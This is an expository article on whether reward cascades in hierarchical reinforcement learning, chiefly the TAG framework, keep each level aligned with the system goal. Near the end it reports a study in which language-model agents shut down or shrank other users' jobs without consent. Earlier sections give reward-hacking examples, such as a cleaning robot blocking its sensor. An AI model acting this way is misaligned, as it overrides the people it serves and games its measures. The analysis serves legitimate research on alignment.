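# Reward cascades in hierarchical reinforcement learning: do sub-agent rewards keep each level aligned with the overall goal?

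## What is a reward cascade, and when is a level aligned?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which agents at several levels work on the same task. An agent here is a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called its reward. Agents at the bottom level act in the real environment, for instance by steering a robot. Agents at each higher level direct the ones below them, called their sub-agents. The designers of a single-agent system write one reward, but a hierarchy needs a reward for every level, and its designers have to decide where each one comes from.

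In a reward cascade, the rewards that each level computes train the agents at the next level up. *TAG* (Paolo, Benechehab and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for building hierarchies of any depth, and claims that such a "cascade of reward signals" aligns the objectives of the individual agents with the goal of the whole system. The claim is plausible but too vague to check. To check it, we first need an account of what a reward does to a learner, and then a definition of "aligned".

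### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

At each time step an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. Its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

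$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Murphy's book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a vertical corridor of five cells. The agent can move up or down, and the episode ends when it enters either end cell. Entering the bottom end yields a reward of 1, and every other move yields 0. The three cells in between are $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, from top to bottom. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking straight down gives a return of 1 from $s_3$, 0.9 from $s_2$ and 0.81 from $s_1$. Delay lowers the return, so the agent learns to take the shortest path to the reward. With $\gamma = 0$, only the last step down has a nonzero return. With $\gamma = 1$, going up from $s_2$ and then back down to the bottom gives the same return as going straight down.

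The value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The difference between them is the advantage:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

Suppose the agent in the corridor flips a fair coin in every cell to choose between moving up and down. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of $s_2$ is then about 0.38. Moving down once and then going back to coin flips has a value of about 0.60, and moving up once has a value of about 0.15. The advantage is therefore 0.225 for down and −0.225 for up. Many learning algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more likely. The agent needs no information about the task beyond these numbers, so whoever sets the reward determines what the agent learns to do.

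### Why designers split a learner into levels

An agent can learn to navigate a corridor without a hierarchy. Murphy illustrates why one helps on longer tasks with a trip from San Francisco to New York. The traveller picks an airline, then a way to get to the airport, and only then a sequence of muscle movements. A learner that treats the whole trip as one sequence of motor commands gets feedback only at the end, and has to work out which commands mattered.

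*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, describes how levels can help. Hundreds of elementary steps may reduce to a handful of upper-level decisions, which makes it easier to trace a good or bad result to its cause. The agent can explore by trying whole behaviours instead of single steps. It can also reuse a skill learned for one task, such as opening a door, in another.

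A separate reason to use a hierarchy is to control many agents. If each robot has five possible actions, a single controller has to choose among 625 joint actions for four robots and 390,625 for eight. In a hierarchy, each upper-level agent deals with only a few sub-agents.

A hierarchy can lower the best achievable performance but cannot raise it, because elementary actions alone can always express the best possible policy. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. An agent with a rigid door-opening skill may never get through, while a slower, flat learner could find the motion. Dividing the task badly can also slow learning. The most important drawback for alignment is that designers must get several rewards right, and those rewards can conflict.

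### Three places a reward can come from

The simplest choice is to train every level on the reward from the environment, as the option-critic method does. An option is a skill with its own policy and its own rule for when to stop. Option-critic trains both the skills and the policy that chooses among them on the main task reward, so the levels have no separate goals that could conflict. But as Murphy notes, the method can work poorly when rewards are rare, since a skill gets no credit until the whole task produces a reward.

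In feudal reinforcement learning, a manager sets a goal for the worker below it, and the worker receives a pseudo-reward, an artificial reward for reaching that goal. Only the top manager receives the reward from the environment, a principle called reward hiding. Workers learn faster because a nearby goal gives frequent feedback, but a worker sent to the wrong room still receives the full pseudo-reward for going there. Some designs link the worker's reward more closely to the overall goal. For example, *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives an alignment guarantee for lower levels from the advantage of the policy above them.

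In a reward cascade, the environment rewards the bottom level directly, and each higher level gets its reward from the level below. Each bottom-level agent has a communication function that turns the agent's observations and rewards into a message and a reward for the level above. The upper-level agent learns from that reward, and its own communication function produces a reward for the next level, and so on to the top.

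| Source of the reward | Who computes it | Who learns from it | Where the environment's reward enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | The environment, by a rule that the designers wrote | Agents at every level | At every level |
| The level above | A manager, by comparing the result with the goal it set | The workers it directs | At the top |
| The level below (cascade) | Sub-agents, through their communication functions | The agents that direct them | At the bottom |

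In a feudal hierarchy, the top agent receives the true task reward, and the risk is that workers may do exactly what they were told without advancing the task. A cascade gives the true task reward to the bottom agents instead, so the risk shifts to the managers, who can collect a high reward while the task goes badly if the communication functions below them drop or distort information on its way up. Many systems mix the two reward sources, commonly by training the skills on their own pseudo-reward and the policy that chooses among them on the environment's reward.

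### Three strengths of alignment

The global objective, $J$, is the quantity that the designers want the whole system to maximise. A local reward, $r$, is the reward that trains one agent. "Aligned" can mean at least three things.

The most demanding is that the local reward ranks outcomes as the global objective does. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, a method for tuning systems made of several AI components, call this local-global alignment. For any two outputs $y$ and $y'$ of the same component, with the other parts held fixed,

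$$r(y) \ge r(y') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[J \mid y] \ge \mathbb{E}[J \mid y'].$$

Two outputs can get different local rewards even if their global results are equal. But if their local rewards are equal, their global results must be equal too, because the condition applies in both directions.

A weaker property is a shared maximiser, which means that the output with the highest local reward is also the best one for the system. The local reward may still rank the other outputs differently from the global objective. Statistical alignment is weaker still and differs in kind, because it only requires that an improvement in the local reward usually improves the global objective.

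*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows how these differ. A robot cleans a three-room house. A clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3. The robot's reward is the number of clean rooms.

| Rooms the robot cleans | Local reward (number of rooms) | Global objective (worth to the owner) |
|---|---|---|
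| All three | 3 | 5.5 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |
| Kitchen only | 1 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Cleaning everything scores highest on both measures, but they rank the two middle rows in opposite order. This does no harm if the robot can clean the whole house. If the battery lasts only long enough for either the attic and bedroom or the kitchen alone, the robot will pick the two small rooms and the owner will be worse off. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often settles on policies short of the best, so agreement on the best policy alone guarantees little about the policy that training produces.

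The room count in the same table scores well on statistical measures. It orders five of the six possible pairs of outcomes correctly, or 83%. The local rewards that Wu and colleagues trained ordered 78% of pairs correctly, averaged over five systems. If the four outcomes are equally likely, the correlation between the table's two columns is 0.92.

A high correlation can still mislead, because it describes only the behaviour that was sampled. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the stand-in reward correlates with the true one. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the stand-in leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. For example, suppose the cleaning robot has a fifth possible outcome, in which it blocks a sensor that then registers four clean rooms when there are none. The base policy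 never produces this outcome, so the measured correlation is still 0.92. But a robot that maximises the count will block the sensor, and the owner's result falls from an average of 2.75 to zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps this definition and describes the earlier paper's remedy, a penalty that holds the learned policy close to the base policy when the correlation is weak.

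A local reward can rank outcomes correctly and still favour the wrong policy, because learning algorithms maximise averages. Without the attic-and-bedroom row in the table, the room count ranks the remaining three outcomes perfectly. A policy that always cleans the kitchen has an average local reward of 1 and an average worth of 3. A policy that cleans everything half the time and nothing the other half has an average local reward of 1.5 and an average worth of 2.75. The local reward therefore favours the second policy, which is worth less to the owner.

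Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. They call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. Over all policies, including randomised ones, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank every policy identically. This means that a cascade can rank outcomes correctly and still be unsafe to optimise. However, they also show that less trivial unhackable pairs exist for any finite set of policies.

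All of these definitions also assume that the other parts of the hierarchy stay fixed, but those parts change during training. For example, an instruction to clean the kitchen is good as long as the worker that receives it cleans kitchens well, and that worker is still learning. Murphy describes how the manager cannot easily distinguish the effects of its own choices from the effects of changes in the worker's policy. A local reward that was aligned earlier in training may therefore have to be fitted again.

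### Aligned with what?

So far we have taken the global objective as given, but designers seldom have it in a form that a machine can compute. They instead write down a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the goal, and optimising the proxy can make it diverge from the goal. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that turned away their most qualified applicants to look more selective, with selectivity as the proxy, and rise in the rankings.

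The word "aligned" therefore covers both whether the levels of a hierarchy agree with the reward at the bottom and whether that reward reflects what the designers want. Success on one is no evidence of success on the other. If the rewards for a university's departments, faculties and president match perfectly but are all based on the rejection rate, every level will turn away good applicants, and better agreement between levels will make the outcome worse.

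One reason to expect trouble with the reward at the bottom arises when designers learn it from human judgements. People tend to rate a situation partly for what it leads to. For example, a full fuel tank is good because it gets the car home. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, in a small example, that a learner can end up severely misaligned if it treats such ratings as measures of what is good in itself, even if it confuses means with ends only slightly.

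People also care how an agent does a task, not just whether it finishes. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, observe that researchers have used separate rewards for separate levels since the early feudal work, but have mostly assumed the rewards were given and paid little attention to designing them. In their scheme, the upper level's reward depends on the previous subtask as well as the next one, so it can express a preference about order, such as bedroom before kitchen. They prove that such rewards can express strictly more than a single flat reward on states and actions. A cascade that only adds up a flat reward from the bottom cannot recover a preference about order at higher levels unless the state records the order.

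A cascade can address only whether the levels agree with each other. At best, it passes the bottom level's reward upward unchanged, including any flaws. Paolo and colleagues require only this of a cascade, since they define the system's overall goal as performance in the real environment and measure that performance by the reward the bottom level receives.

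## How do rewards travel up the hierarchy in the TAG framework?

Paolo and colleagues at a Huawei laboratory in France released TAG (short for TAME Agent Framework) in February 2025. TAME is a theory of how living things are organised, and because of it, agents in TAG steer their sub-agents without giving them goals.

### The biological model

Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, argues that every agent consists of parts that are agents too. A cell regulates its own chemistry, a group of cells builds an organ, and the whole animal looks for food. A goal here is a state that a system works to reach and returns to after a disturbance. Levin's laboratory produced tadpoles with their eyes, nostrils and jaws in the wrong places, and most still grew into largely normal frogs. The organs moved along unusual paths and stopped once the face was correctly arranged.

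A higher level can change its parts' options so that they serve its goal by pursuing their own. Levin's everyday example is someone who locks the refrigerator at night and puts the keys somewhere inconvenient. Their appetite at midnight is as strong as ever, but eating takes more effort. Levin also describes a mechanism based on shared stress. When a developing organ is in the wrong place, it gives off a stress signal, and the surrounding cells react as if the stress were their own. They can reduce it by moving out of the way.

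TAG adopts only part of this model. An upper-level agent influences its sub-agents through their surroundings, but it can change only what they observe. TAG has no counterpart to shared stress, because an agent's difficulties lower its neighbours' rewards only if the environment's reward rule makes them do so.

*Mind Everywhere*, a 2026 restatement of the theory, describes collective agents whose goals differ in scale from those of their parts. For example, cells together maintain the shape of a frog's face, which no single cell does. In the systems that Paolo and colleagues built, by contrast, the top agent's reward is just the sum of the bottom agents' rewards, so the top level adds no new goal.

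Harmony isn't guaranteed in biology either, since Levin's nested agents compete as well as cooperate, both with their neighbours and across levels. Whether a cascade aligns its levels therefore depends on the rewards the designers choose.

### Each level is the environment of the level above

TAG's central idea, which Paolo and colleagues call LevelEnv, is to give a level of agents the same interface as an ordinary environment. An agent sends actions to the level below and gets observations and rewards back.

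Designers can therefore place a standard learning algorithm at any level and stack as many levels as they like. The project's code repository, GPaolo's *TAG (TAME Agent Framework)*, lists language-model agents among the types a hierarchy can include, although the published experiments use only small neural networks.

Write $i$ for an agent and $l$ for its level. The agent has four components:

- **An observation space.** The agent's observation $o_i^{l-1}$ is the list of messages from its sub-agents. At the bottom level it comes from the real environment.
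- **An action space.** The agent's action $a_i^l$ becomes part of what its sub-agents observe. At the bottom level it is a real action, such as moving left.
- **A policy.** The policy $\pi_i^l$ chooses the action, given the observation from below and the action $a_i^{l+1}$ received from above.
- **A communication function.** This function, $\phi_i^l$, produces the message and the reward that go up.

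In symbols, the policy and the communication function are

$$a_i^l = \pi_i^l\left(a_i^{l+1},\, o_i^{l-1}\right), \qquad \left(m_i^l,\, r_i^l\right) = \phi_i^l\left(o_i^{l-1},\, r_i^{l-1}\right).$$

### The step algorithm

A single procedure, called "step", runs at every level. It has thirteen lines:

1. The level receives a list of actions from the level above (line 1).
2. Each agent chooses its own action with its policy (line 2).
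3. The level passes these actions down by calling the step procedure of the level below, which returns new observations and rewards (line 3).
4. Each agent applies its communication function to what it has just received, and so produces a message and a reward (line 4).
5. During training, each agent stores the action from above, its observation, its own action and the rewards from below. It then updates its policy (lines 5 to 10).
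6. The level gathers its agents' messages into one list and their rewards into another, and returns both lists to the level above (lines 11 to 13).

The call in line 3 runs the same procedure one level down, and this repeats until the bottom level acts in the real environment. Actions therefore pass down through every level before any reward passes up.

In step 5, an agent updates using the rewards that came from below. The reward it computes in step 4 is used only to train the level above. An agent that reported its results badly would therefore distort its manager's learning without changing its own reward for that time step.

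### One time step with numbers

The three-level systems that Paolo and colleagues tested have four agents at the bottom, two in the middle and one at the top. Each middle agent directs two bottom agents. Suppose every level acts once and the environment then gives the bottom agents rewards of 1, 0, 2 and −1. The communication function in these systems adds up the rewards it receives.

| Level | Rewards received from below | Total for each agent | Rewards passed up |
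|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom (four agents) | 1; 0; 2; −1 (from the environment) | 1; 0; 2; −1 | 1; 0; 2; −1 |
| Middle (two agents) | 1 and 0; 2 and −1 | 1; 1 | 1; 1 |
| Top (one agent) | 1 and 1 | 2 | None |

The top agent's total reward of 2 is the sum of the four rewards at the bottom. It receives this total as two equal rewards, so it cannot detect from them that one bottom agent has just received −1. The middle agent above that bottom agent receives the −1 separately.

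Line 7 of the published algorithm stores the rewards from below as a list, but a standard learning algorithm needs a single number. Paolo and colleagues do not specify how an agent turns the list into a number. The natural reading is that the agent adds up the rewards, since the communication function adds up the same list, and the table is based on that assumption.

*Reinforcement Networks* (Kryzhanovskiy, Glazyrina and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from Lomonosov Moscow State University that uses a modified version of the TAG code, fills this gap. It splits TAG's communication function in two, one for the message and one for the reward passed up. It also adds a third function, such as a mean, maximum or weighted sum, that turns an agent's list of incoming rewards into the number the agent learns from.

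In the experiments, the reward passed up is an average instead of a sum. With the numbers above, each middle agent would pass up 0.5 instead of 1. In a symmetrical hierarchy this changes only the scale, and the PPO agents in both papers normalise their advantages before each update, which removes most of the effect. The choice matters more when the groups differ in size. If one middle agent directs three workers and the other directs one, and every agent averages, an extra point for the lone worker raises the top agent's reward three times as much as an extra point for any of the other three.

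### Levels that act at different speeds

Upper levels can also act less often than lower ones. In the three-level TAG systems, the middle level chooses a new action every two steps of the bottom level, and the top level every two steps of the middle level, so the top agent makes one decision for every four steps in the real environment. The step algorithm above shows only one lower-level step per call, so it doesn't specify how an agent combines rewards from several steps. Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues suggest adding up the rewards over those steps and averaging the messages.

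Levels that act at different speeds can become misaligned even when the rewards add up perfectly, because they may discount later rewards differently. Paolo and colleagues list a single discount factor of 0.99 for each system. If every agent applies it once per decision, a reward at the end of a 100-step episode is 100 decisions away for a bottom agent that acts every step, but only 25 for a top agent that acts every four steps. The bottom agent then gives that reward about 37% of its full weight, and the top agent about 78%.

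Suppose the team can have 1 point immediately or 2 points at the end of the episode. The late reward is worth 1.56 to the top agent, so its training favours waiting. It is worth only 0.73 to a bottom agent, whose training favours taking the 1 point immediately. If the designers care about the total score for the episode, the top agent's training fits their goal better than the training of the bottom agents, which act in the environment.

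### What an upper-level agent can change

A manager in TAG can influence its workers only by adding to what they observe. It cannot reward them, as a manager in feudal reinforcement learning does. Paolo and colleagues present this as a strength because upper levels can guide lower ones without specifying exact goals, and the lower levels keep their autonomy.

The network sizes show how narrow this channel is. In the simplest two-level system, on a task called Simple Spread, each of the four workers at the bottom level observes 24 numbers that describe the real environment and one that is the manager's signal. The manager observes the workers' four sets of 24 joined together, or 96 numbers. It sends each worker one of five signals, which makes 625 possible combinations.

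The signals have no meaning at the start of training. A bottom agent that receives signal 3 will respond to it consistently only if doing so has tended to raise its own reward. Signals can still be very useful when agents need to coordinate. Suppose two agents are equally close to the same target and would collide if both went there. If the manager reliably sends one agent signal 3 and the other signal 0, they can learn a convention about which one goes, and both benefit.

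The arrangement fails when an action that benefits the team lowers one agent's reward. Suppose robots A and B meet in a narrow passage. If A backs up, A loses 1 point and B gains 3. The manager's summed reward rises by 2, so the manager learns to send A whatever signal has usually led it to back up. But backing up lowers A's own reward, so A learns to ignore the signal. A feudal manager could solve the problem by rewarding A for backing up, and in Levin's account shared stress would push a cell in A's position to move. TAG has neither mechanism. Paolo and colleagues name Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies, an earlier system in which a manager assigns goals to its workers, as the closest work to their own.

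Bottom agents respond to the manager's signals in practice. Paolo and colleagues examined two of their two-level systems on Simple Spread. In each episode, they recorded which of the manager's signals most often accompanied each action of a bottom agent. The pairing stayed constant over many episodes and shifted only gradually during training when the signal was addressed to that agent, but it changed from one episode to the next when the signal was addressed to a different agent.

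This is good evidence that information flows down the hierarchy, but measuring how much the signals improve the team's score would require a comparison with a system whose signals are scrambled.

### The experiments

Paolo and colleagues tested TAG on two simulated tasks, each with four agents and episodes of at most 100 steps. In Simple Spread, from the MPE collection, the agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Balance, from the VMAS collection, they hold up a line that supports a package and must carry the package to a goal without dropping it. The researchers trained every system for two million steps with each of five random seeds.

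The agents learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that makes actions with a positive advantage more likely but limits how far the policy can move in one update. At the upper levels, some systems use MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO in which the agents share a value estimate based on all of their observations. Neither algorithm reuses old experience, which suits a hierarchy because experience goes out of date as the other agents change.

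| System | Levels | Learning algorithm | Message passed up | Reward passed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2PPO | 2 | PPO throughout | All observations from below | Sum |
| MAPPO-PPO | 2 | PPO at the bottom, MAPPO above | All observations from below | Sum |
| 3PPO | 3 | PPO throughout | All observations from below | Sum |
| 2MAPPO-PPO | 3 | PPO at the bottom, MAPPO above | All observations from below | Sum |
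| 3PPO-comm | 3 | PPO throughout | Eight numbers from a learned compression | Sum |

Paolo and colleagues compared these systems with three baselines that have no hierarchy. In I-PPO, each agent learns independently. In MAPPO, the agents share a value estimate. In plain PPO, a single controller chooses the actions of all four agents at once, from 625 possible combinations in Simple Spread and 6,561 in Balance.

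The Simple Spread comparison also included a hand-written rule that assigns each agent a landmark and sends it there by the shortest path. Only 3PPO and 2MAPPO-PPO, both with three levels, matched this rule, and every other system got less reward. MAPPO and I-PPO eventually performed about as well as the two-level hierarchies but needed more training. Plain PPO performed poorly on both tasks.

Paolo and colleagues conclude that deeper hierarchies learn faster and perform better in the end, but the two- and three-level systems they compare differ in more than depth. The manager in the two-level systems acts at every step, while the upper levels of the three-level systems act less often. Only the three-level systems trained with a small bonus for keeping their choices varied, which encourages exploration. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result. The number of options matters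 too, at least for the PPO systems. On Simple Spread, the top agent in 3PPO chooses among 25 combinations of signals, while the manager in 2PPO chooses among 625.

### Learned messages give mixed results

3PPO-comm was the only system that learned part of its communication function. Its messages come from autoencoders, which are neural networks trained to compress an input and then rebuild it as closely as possible. Each agent has its own autoencoder, which compresses the agent's observation to eight numbers.

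In the Balance task, 3PPO-comm earned significantly more reward than the baselines. In Simple Spread, it did worse than the systems that passed observations up unchanged. This may be because an autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the observation, whether or not the level above needs it. Suppose an observation contains ten numbers that vary widely but do not affect the task, and one that varies little but shows whether two agents are about to collide. Dropping the collision number would barely increase the reconstruction error, but the manager would lose the information it needs most.

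The manager's reward would still be correct, since 3PPO-comm passes up the same sum as the other systems. The manager would learn that some time steps go badly but couldn't observe why. Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that the messages are learned independently of performance, and they leave it to future work to train messages that improve performance.

### A follow-up with a different result

Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues reran 3PPO on both tasks, this time for four million steps. 3PPO again did much better than independent PPO agents on Simple Spread, but on Balance the independent agents reached higher final rewards. The researchers suggest that too much hierarchy may prevent the small, quick corrections that Balance requires.

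Bridged-3PPO adds direct links between the top agent and the four bottom agents, skipping the middle level. On Balance, it matched the independent agents' final reward in about two-thirds as many steps. On Simple Spread, its reward levelled off sooner than 3PPO's, after a brief dip early in training.

In the Balance task, the agents' rewards cannot conflict. All four agents receive the same reward, based on how much closer the package has come to the goal, with a large penalty if it falls. The reward passed up is the average of these four, so it equals the reward at the bottom. 3PPO still did worse than agents with no hierarchy, so agreement between the levels' rewards is not enough to make a hierarchy perform well.

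The bridges cannot have helped by correcting the rewards either, since averaging in more copies of the same number doesn't change the average. The improvement more likely came from a shorter path for observations and signals. TAG's own successes may also have come from something other than its reward cascade.

### Does the cascade align the agents?

The TAG framework places almost no restriction on the communication function, although Paolo and colleagues present alignment as a property of the framework. Any alignment must therefore come from the particular function that the designers choose. A function that always passes up a reward of 0 fits the definition, but a manager above it would have nothing to learn from. A function that passes up only the best worker's reward also fits, but it would train a manager to help one worker at the expense of the rest. All five systems used a sum fixed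 in advance as their communication function.

When rewards are summed, the claim holds best for the top agent. At each time step, its reward equals the total the bottom level earned, apart from the differences in discounting described above. A middle agent's reward covers only its own two workers, so it can rise even when the other pair loses more than those two gain.

The case for alignment is weakest at the bottom level. Agents there receive the same rewards from the environment as they would without a hierarchy, so if a bottom agent's reward conflicts with the team's total, adding two levels above it does not remove the conflict. Signals from above may help the agents coordinate, but, as with the robots in the passage, they cannot make an action worthwhile for an agent if it lowers that agent's own reward.

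The experiments could not have revealed such a conflict, because Paolo and colleagues measured success by the average reward from the environment, which is also what the cascade adds up. They did not test any agent's local reward against a separate global objective. They also never varied the reward that agents pass up, so the results do not separate the effect of the cascade from the effects of the signals, the messages or the slower upper levels.

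A direct test would be fairly simple in a simulator. Researchers could save a state, change one agent's action while keeping the other agents' policies fixed, and run the simulation forward. Repeating this many times would show how often a change that raises the agent's own reward also raises the team's total, the kind of ranking Wu and colleagues checked for their AI components. A second experiment could replace the sum with other functions and keep everything else the same. If performance barely changed, the cascade would explain little of the results on Simple Spread.

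There is also no proof that training converges when all levels learn at once. Paolo and colleagues leave convergence guarantees for deep hierarchies to future work. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* offers some of the theory that TAG lacks, but for a feudal design. It also warns that badly specified rewards at intermediate levels can lead sub-managers to compete.

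Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues propose letting agents learn which reward to pass up. The number an agent reports would count as an action and be judged by the agent's own reward, so the agent would have no particular reason to report accurately. They have not yet tried this, and used the fixed average in all their experiments. They describe training reward and communication functions as one of the most promising directions for future research.

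## Does adding up the lower level's rewards give the whole system the right goal?

Every system that Paolo and colleagues tested sends the sum of the lower level's rewards to the level above. Whether a sum gives the top agent the right goal depends on the goal, who reports to whom and what the workers learn from. The numerical examples below are invented. Each illustrates one way a sum can fail, but not how often that happens in practice.

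### When a sum is enough

Suppose a three-level hierarchy has $N$ bottom agents with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and each agent reports to exactly one superior. Each middle agent $j$ adds up the rewards of its own workers, the set $W_j$, and the top agent adds up the middle agents' totals. Every bottom reward then enters the top agent's total exactly once:

$$R_{\text{top}} = \sum_j \sum_{i \in W_j} r_i = \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

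The same substitution works for any number of levels. If the global objective is the sum of the bottom rewards and the levels discount later rewards consistently, the top agent's reward is the global objective. A middle agent's total is aligned in the same way only if its decisions don't affect the other groups' rewards.

This argument covers rewards that agents have already received. Some designs add up predictions of future reward instead, and then the learning algorithm matters too. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) studies an agent built from sub-agents with separate reward functions. Each sub-agent reports a value for every available action, and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest total. The system reaches a globally optimal policy if the sub-agents use Sarsa, which values an action by what follows under the policy the system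 actually uses. It does not if they use Q-learning, because each sub-agent then assumes that the actions best for itself will follow. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the resulting estimates ["selfish"](#).

Suppose a delivery robot has one sub-agent for parcels and one for letters. Going left leads to a junction where the robot can earn 10 from parcels or 10 from letters, but not both. Going right earns 6 from each. With Q-learning, each sub-agent values going left at 10, as if it alone would decide at the junction. The arbitrator adds up the values, compares 20 with 12, and sends the robot left, where it earns only 10. With Sarsa, the two values for going left add up to 10, because the robot can take only one of the rewards, and the arbitrator correctly sends it right. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*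 notes that adding up separately learned values has still worked well in practice.

### Workers whose rewards conflict

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes vertical alignment, between a subsystem's goals and higher-level goals, from horizontal alignment, between the goals of different subsystems. Adding up the workers' rewards can give the manager the right goal even when the workers' goals conflict with each other.

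The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two workers each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

| Worker A | Worker B | A's reward | B's reward | Manager's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The manager's sum ranks the outcomes correctly. But each worker earns more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), even though both would be better off if both cooperated. As with the robots in the narrow passage, a signal from the manager cannot change these payoffs, so workers that learn from their own rewards will defect whatever they observe. The manager then earns 2 after every signal, so every signal has an advantage of zero and the manager has nothing to learn from.

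Training both workers on the sum of their rewards solves the problem. If B cooperates, A earns 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting; if B defects, A earns 5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore dominant, the best choice whatever the other worker does.

Workers don't always have to share everything. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate how much of its own reward each agent can keep. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent $i$ ends up with

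$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

At $s = 1/n$, each agent receives the team total divided by $n$, which is equivalent to training on the sum. In the game above, cooperation is dominant if each worker keeps less than 60% of its own reward. At exactly 60%, a worker whose partner cooperates earns 3 whether or not it cooperates.

The share of its own reward that each agent can keep often shrinks as the team grows. In one game that Willis and colleagues analyse, each player either gains 1 by defecting or gives the others a total of 3 by cooperating. Each player can keep at most 75% with two players and 60% with three, and the same rule gives 25% for ten. But in a three-player version where each player's cooperation helps only one neighbour, the limit stays at 75%, as long as each player gives the rest to the one whose choices affect it. Designers who know which workers affect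 each other can therefore avoid pooling the whole team's rewards. Pooling makes it harder for a worker to trace a team result to its own actions, a problem that difference rewards address.

Language-model agents that serve different users also do worse as a group than a single coordinator that serves everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers each asked an agent to run jobs on a shared overnight budget too small for all of them. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for teams whose agents could message each other and 7% for teams whose agents could not.

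Conflict explains only part of that gap, because many agents in larger teams never acted. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues also added a lead agent to the Claude teams and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then outperformed the coordinator, even when the lead could only give advice. These agents followed instructions that could leave their own users worse off. The workers in the prisoner's dilemma, which learn only from their own rewards, would have no incentive to follow such instructions.

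### Goals that do not add up

Suppose two workers each build half of a bridge. Under one plan, their rewards for progress are 10 and 0, and under another they are 4 and 4. The first plan has the higher sum, 10 to 8, but produces no usable bridge. The lower of the two rewards reflects the goal better, since it is 0 under the first plan and 4 under the second.

A communication function could send up the minimum of the workers' rewards instead of their sum. The minimum of several minimums is still the overall minimum, so this works at any depth. But it can fail when workers earn their rewards at different times. If one worker earns 10 in the first step and the other earns 10 in the second, the minimum is 0 in both steps, even though both workers finish their halves. The function would have to compare the workers' accumulated progress rather than their rewards at each step.

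Training the workers on the minimum can also lead both to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each worker would then earn 3 if both cooperate, 0 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Cooperating is best if the other worker cooperates, but defecting is best if the other defects. The pair could therefore settle on both cooperating or both defecting, whereas training on the sum makes cooperating best whatever the other worker does.

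Adding up rewards can also mislead when the system needs only one working part. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) examines a game in which two agents each decide whether to repair a component. Suppose a repair costs 2, an outage costs 10, and the system runs if at least one agent makes a repair.

| Agents that make a repair | True team reward | Closest estimate that adds one number per agent |
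|---|---|---|
| Neither | −10 | −7.5 |
| One | −2 | −4.5 |
| Both | −4 | −1.5 |

A repair improves the team's result by 8 if the other agent does nothing and worsens it by 2 if the other agent also makes a repair. An additive estimate has to give each repair a single value, here 3, the average of 8 and −2. Two repairs therefore look best, although one gives a better result. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* uses its game to study value decomposition, a family of methods that includes additive estimates.

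Even when the overall goal is a sum of parts, those parts must be measured in comparable units. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a low-priority subtask with large rewards can override a high-priority one. If one worker earns 1 for every metre it travels and another loses 10 for every collision, a manager trained on the sum will accept a collision to gain 11 extra metres.

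A sum also ignores how the rewards are distributed. In the shared-budget environment, Paliskara and colleagues found that GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher on total value than other episodes of the same scenario, so the total is the wrong measure if users' consent is part of the goal.

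### Agents with two superiors

The definition of TAG allows an agent to report to several superiors, although each agent in the tested hierarchies had only one. If an agent has several superiors, adding up the rewards can count the same reward more than once.

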